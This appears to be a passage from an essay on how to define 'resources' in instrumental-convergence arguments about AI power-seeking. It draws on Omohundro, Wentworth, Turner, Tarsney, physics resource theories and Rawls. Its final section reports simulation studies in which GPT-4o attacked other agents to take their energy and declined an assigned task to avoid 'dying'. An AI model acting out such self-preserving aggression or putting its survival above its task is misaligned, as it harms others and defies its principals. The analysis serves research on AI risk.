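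A resource can be defined by its opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by using it for one purpose instead of another. On this definition, something is a resource if an agent could use it for several goals, but using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. If the agent has only one final goal, these have to be intermediate goals, such as supplying each of two regions. Energy usually qualifies, but a technique such as copper smelting doesn't, because many sites can use it at once. Information fails the test for the same reason, although Omohundro expects agents to seek it.

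The size of the tokens also affects whether using energy in one region has an opportunity cost. With ten one-joule tokens, the agent can use five in one region and still supply everything the other needs. With one ten-joule token, it can supply only one of the two regions.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away. A star's gravitational pull on other distant stars depends on its mass, position and momentum, but not on how the gas inside it moves. An agent that doesn't care about the gas itself therefore cares only about a short summary of the star. Wentworth suggests that resources are a summary of this kind. In a strategy game, a player can eventually move units anywhere and replace buildings, so the player's long-run options depend mainly on resources.

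This definition requires a division into near and far, though not a list of final outcomes. If the game is about to end, the positions of the units may matter more than the player's unspent resources. The definition also relies on the fact that, in our world, a short summary can determine an agent's distant options. Wentworth notes that a universe could be so interconnected that predicting anything would require knowing nearly everything. In such a universe, nothing would be a resource in this sense.

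Turner has suggested that resources are things that tend to increase POWER, a measure of how well an agent can do on average across many reward functions. Suppose an agent is in a room where it can stay forever. A red key would let it move to one other room, and a blue key to any of three others. If the reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 without a key, 2/3 with the red key and 4/5 with the blue key.

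Both keys are resources, and the blue one is worth more. But if the modeller splits the red key's room into four positions the agent can choose among, each with its own independent reward, the red key gives a power of 5/6 and is worth more than the blue one. Turner's definition therefore has the same problem of counting outcomes that resource-based arguments were supposed to avoid.

### When usefulness is part of the definition

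If we define a resource as something that helps with many goals, the claim that resources help with many goals is true by definition and needs no further evidence. Gallow makes this criticism of some definitions of power. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is bound to be useful, but the claim is uninteresting. Gallow observes that cost-free birthday candles, or the cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, would be useful in the same sense, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent AI systems will have birthday candles or dance.

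Defining power in terms of an agent's ends also makes it harder to predict what the agent will seek. If we don't know its ends, we don't know what would count as power for it, or whether its gaining power would leave humans with less.

Tarsney replies that Propositions 1 and 2 are not tautologies, "except perhaps in a sense in which every mathematical truth is a tautology". He values them partly for what they imply about taking risks to gain power. He also points out that Gallow's criticism concerns an agent's power to achieve its own ends, whereas his own definitions concern the lotteries an agent can produce, whatever its ends. We can therefore ask whether money widens an agent's range of lotteries before we know what the agent wants, and it might not.

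This reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. Suppose an agent can already bring about any of 999 outcomes with certainty, and birthday candles would add one more, a cake with lit candles. An agent with candles can do everything it could do without them, so by Proposition 1 a random agent is more likely to take free candles than to leave them, which makes them a strictly convergent means. But if the utilities of the outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the probability of taking the candles is only 50.05%, because just one agent in a thousand likes the cake best and the rest choose at random. Interiority excludes the candles, since they don't help the agent achieve most outcomes.

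The multi-region model allows similar cases. If candles were lying loose on the hill and the agent were indifferent to the hill, Theorem 1 would imply that at least one best strategy picks up a resource there. Theorem 2 also requires the resource to improve the result elsewhere, so it excludes useless candles, but only by making usefulness a condition.

Even if resources are useful by definition, agents may not pursue them. Thorstad separates Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. The second claim depends on what the agent would have to give up. Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent system very little. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

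### Resources relative to what is free

Physicists have developed theories of resources that make this kind of relativity explicit. These theories start with a set of free operations, which are always available to anyone in a given situation. A resource is anything that free operations can't produce. One resource is at least as good as another if free operations can turn the first into the second.

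One such theory concerns heat. Suppose an agent is in a room with a fixed temperature, and anything at that temperature is free. The most work the agent could extract from a container of water is

W = C × [T − T₀ − T₀ ln(T/T₀)]

Here T is the temperature of the water and T₀ that of the room, both measured from absolute zero. C is the heat needed to warm the water by one degree, about 4,190 joules for a litre, which we can treat as constant. In a room at 20°C, a litre of water at 80°C could supply up to about 23,000 joules of work. In a room at 80°C, it could supply none, although the water contains the same amount of energy.

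A litre of water at 20°C can do no work in a room at the same temperature. In a room at 80°C, it could supply about 24,000 joules, because an engine can run on the heat flowing into the water. The amount of free energy, one of the resources on Omohundro's list, therefore depends on the surroundings, but not on anyone's goals.

Another theory concerns two distant laboratories whose staff can do anything they like to their own particles and can telephone each other. These operations can't create entanglement, a kind of correlation between quantum particles that has no counterpart in everyday objects, so entanglement is a resource for the laboratories. It would stop being one if they could also freely send quantum particles to each other intact, because they could then create as much entanglement as they wanted. Similarly, the key in the shed stopped being a resource once the shed and the house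 formed a single region, because the agent no longer needed a token to carry influence between them.

These theories can rank resources without reference to goals. If free operations can turn one resource into another, anyone who has the first can do whatever the second makes possible. This is another version of the copying argument. Like Tarsney's inclusion, it leaves many pairs unranked, because free operations may not be able to turn either resource into the other. The ranking also depends on which operations are free, just as the multi-region model depends on which actions require no tokens.

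### Which bundle is larger

Political philosophers have faced a similar problem in comparing what different people have. John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off members of society. To determine who is worst off, he proposed comparing people's shares of primary goods, which include rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He originally described these as things people normally have a use for whatever their plans in life, which closely resembles the claim of instrumental convergence.

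One share is clearly larger than another if it contains more of every good. Otherwise, comparing them requires weighting the goods. Suppose one share contains 10 units of income and 4 of authority, and another contains 6 of income and 9 of authority. The shares are worth 24 and 21 to someone who values a unit of income twice as much as a unit of authority, but 14 and 15 to someone who values them equally. Any single index must rank the shares differently from at least one of these people, so it can't be neutral between their ends. Tarsney's Proposition 5 concerns a similar obstacle to ranking every pair of positions by power.

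Rawls had ways to reduce the problem. He gave basic liberties priority, so nobody has to weigh them against income. He also expected people with more authority to have more income and wealth. If they do, weights matter only for identifying the worst-off group and comparing its prospects. An AI system's resources might also increase together. If agents can readily exchange money, energy and computing power for one another, a richer agent can have more of all three than a poorer one, and we can rank it higher without knowing their goals. Otherwise, the ranking may depend on those goals.

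Other critics doubted that identical shares are equally useful to everyone. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a person with haemophilia needs expensive treatment to be as safe as other people, so the same income leaves that person worse off. Amartya Sen made a similar argument about people with disabilities. Thomas Nagel objected that primary goods are less useful for some ways of life than for others. Someone who wants to live simply in a close community, for example, may have little use for wealth.

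Rawls later based his list of primary goods on what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than simply on what they would want whatever their plans. This justified the list more clearly, but it required a particular view of which interests matter. The same solution won't work for a list of resources for AI systems if the list is meant to predict the behaviour of agents whose interests nobody knows.

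### Language models with an energy supply

Researchers have recently given language models an explicit resource in simulations and observed what they do with it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. They told the agents that moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reaching an energy source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. They gave the agents no goal, but told them they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs.

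In one test, two neighbouring agents each had 20 units of energy and there were no energy sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models from Google in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that the models acquired from human writing. When they added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that its earlier aggression was more than game-playing. The drop also shows that the result depends strongly on a single sentence of description.

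In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the other side of a lethal area of poison. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial despite the poison, so these models didn't put survival ahead of the assigned task.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a supply of energy, which the models used up by generating text. The models could earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, with harder questions earning more, or give energy to one another. A model that ran out shut down until another donated some. Hansen and colleagues told the models to stay active and to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds.

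When the goal was individual energy, no model donated any. When the goal was the group's total, 29% of one model's actions were donations. Most donations went to the two largest models, which used energy faster than they earned it, and every model ended up using more than it earned.

The researchers also set the price of text in energy:

C = 0.015 × T × S^α

Here C is the cost of a response, T is its length in tokens (small pieces of text, unrelated to the tokens in the multi-region model), and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. The main experiment used α = 0.5, so 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. In the competitive version, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the largest lasted 5.2 on average. With α set to 0, 1,000 tokens cost every model 15 units, and none shut down. The largest model's earnings per unit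 spent rose from 0.38 to 1.51.

In both simulations, the researchers decided what energy was, how agents could get it and what would happen when it ran out. Hansen and colleagues also made energy part of the goal, so their models had a reason to collect it for its own sake. A closer test of instrumental convergence would give agents various final goals that don't mention energy and let them learn which things are useful.
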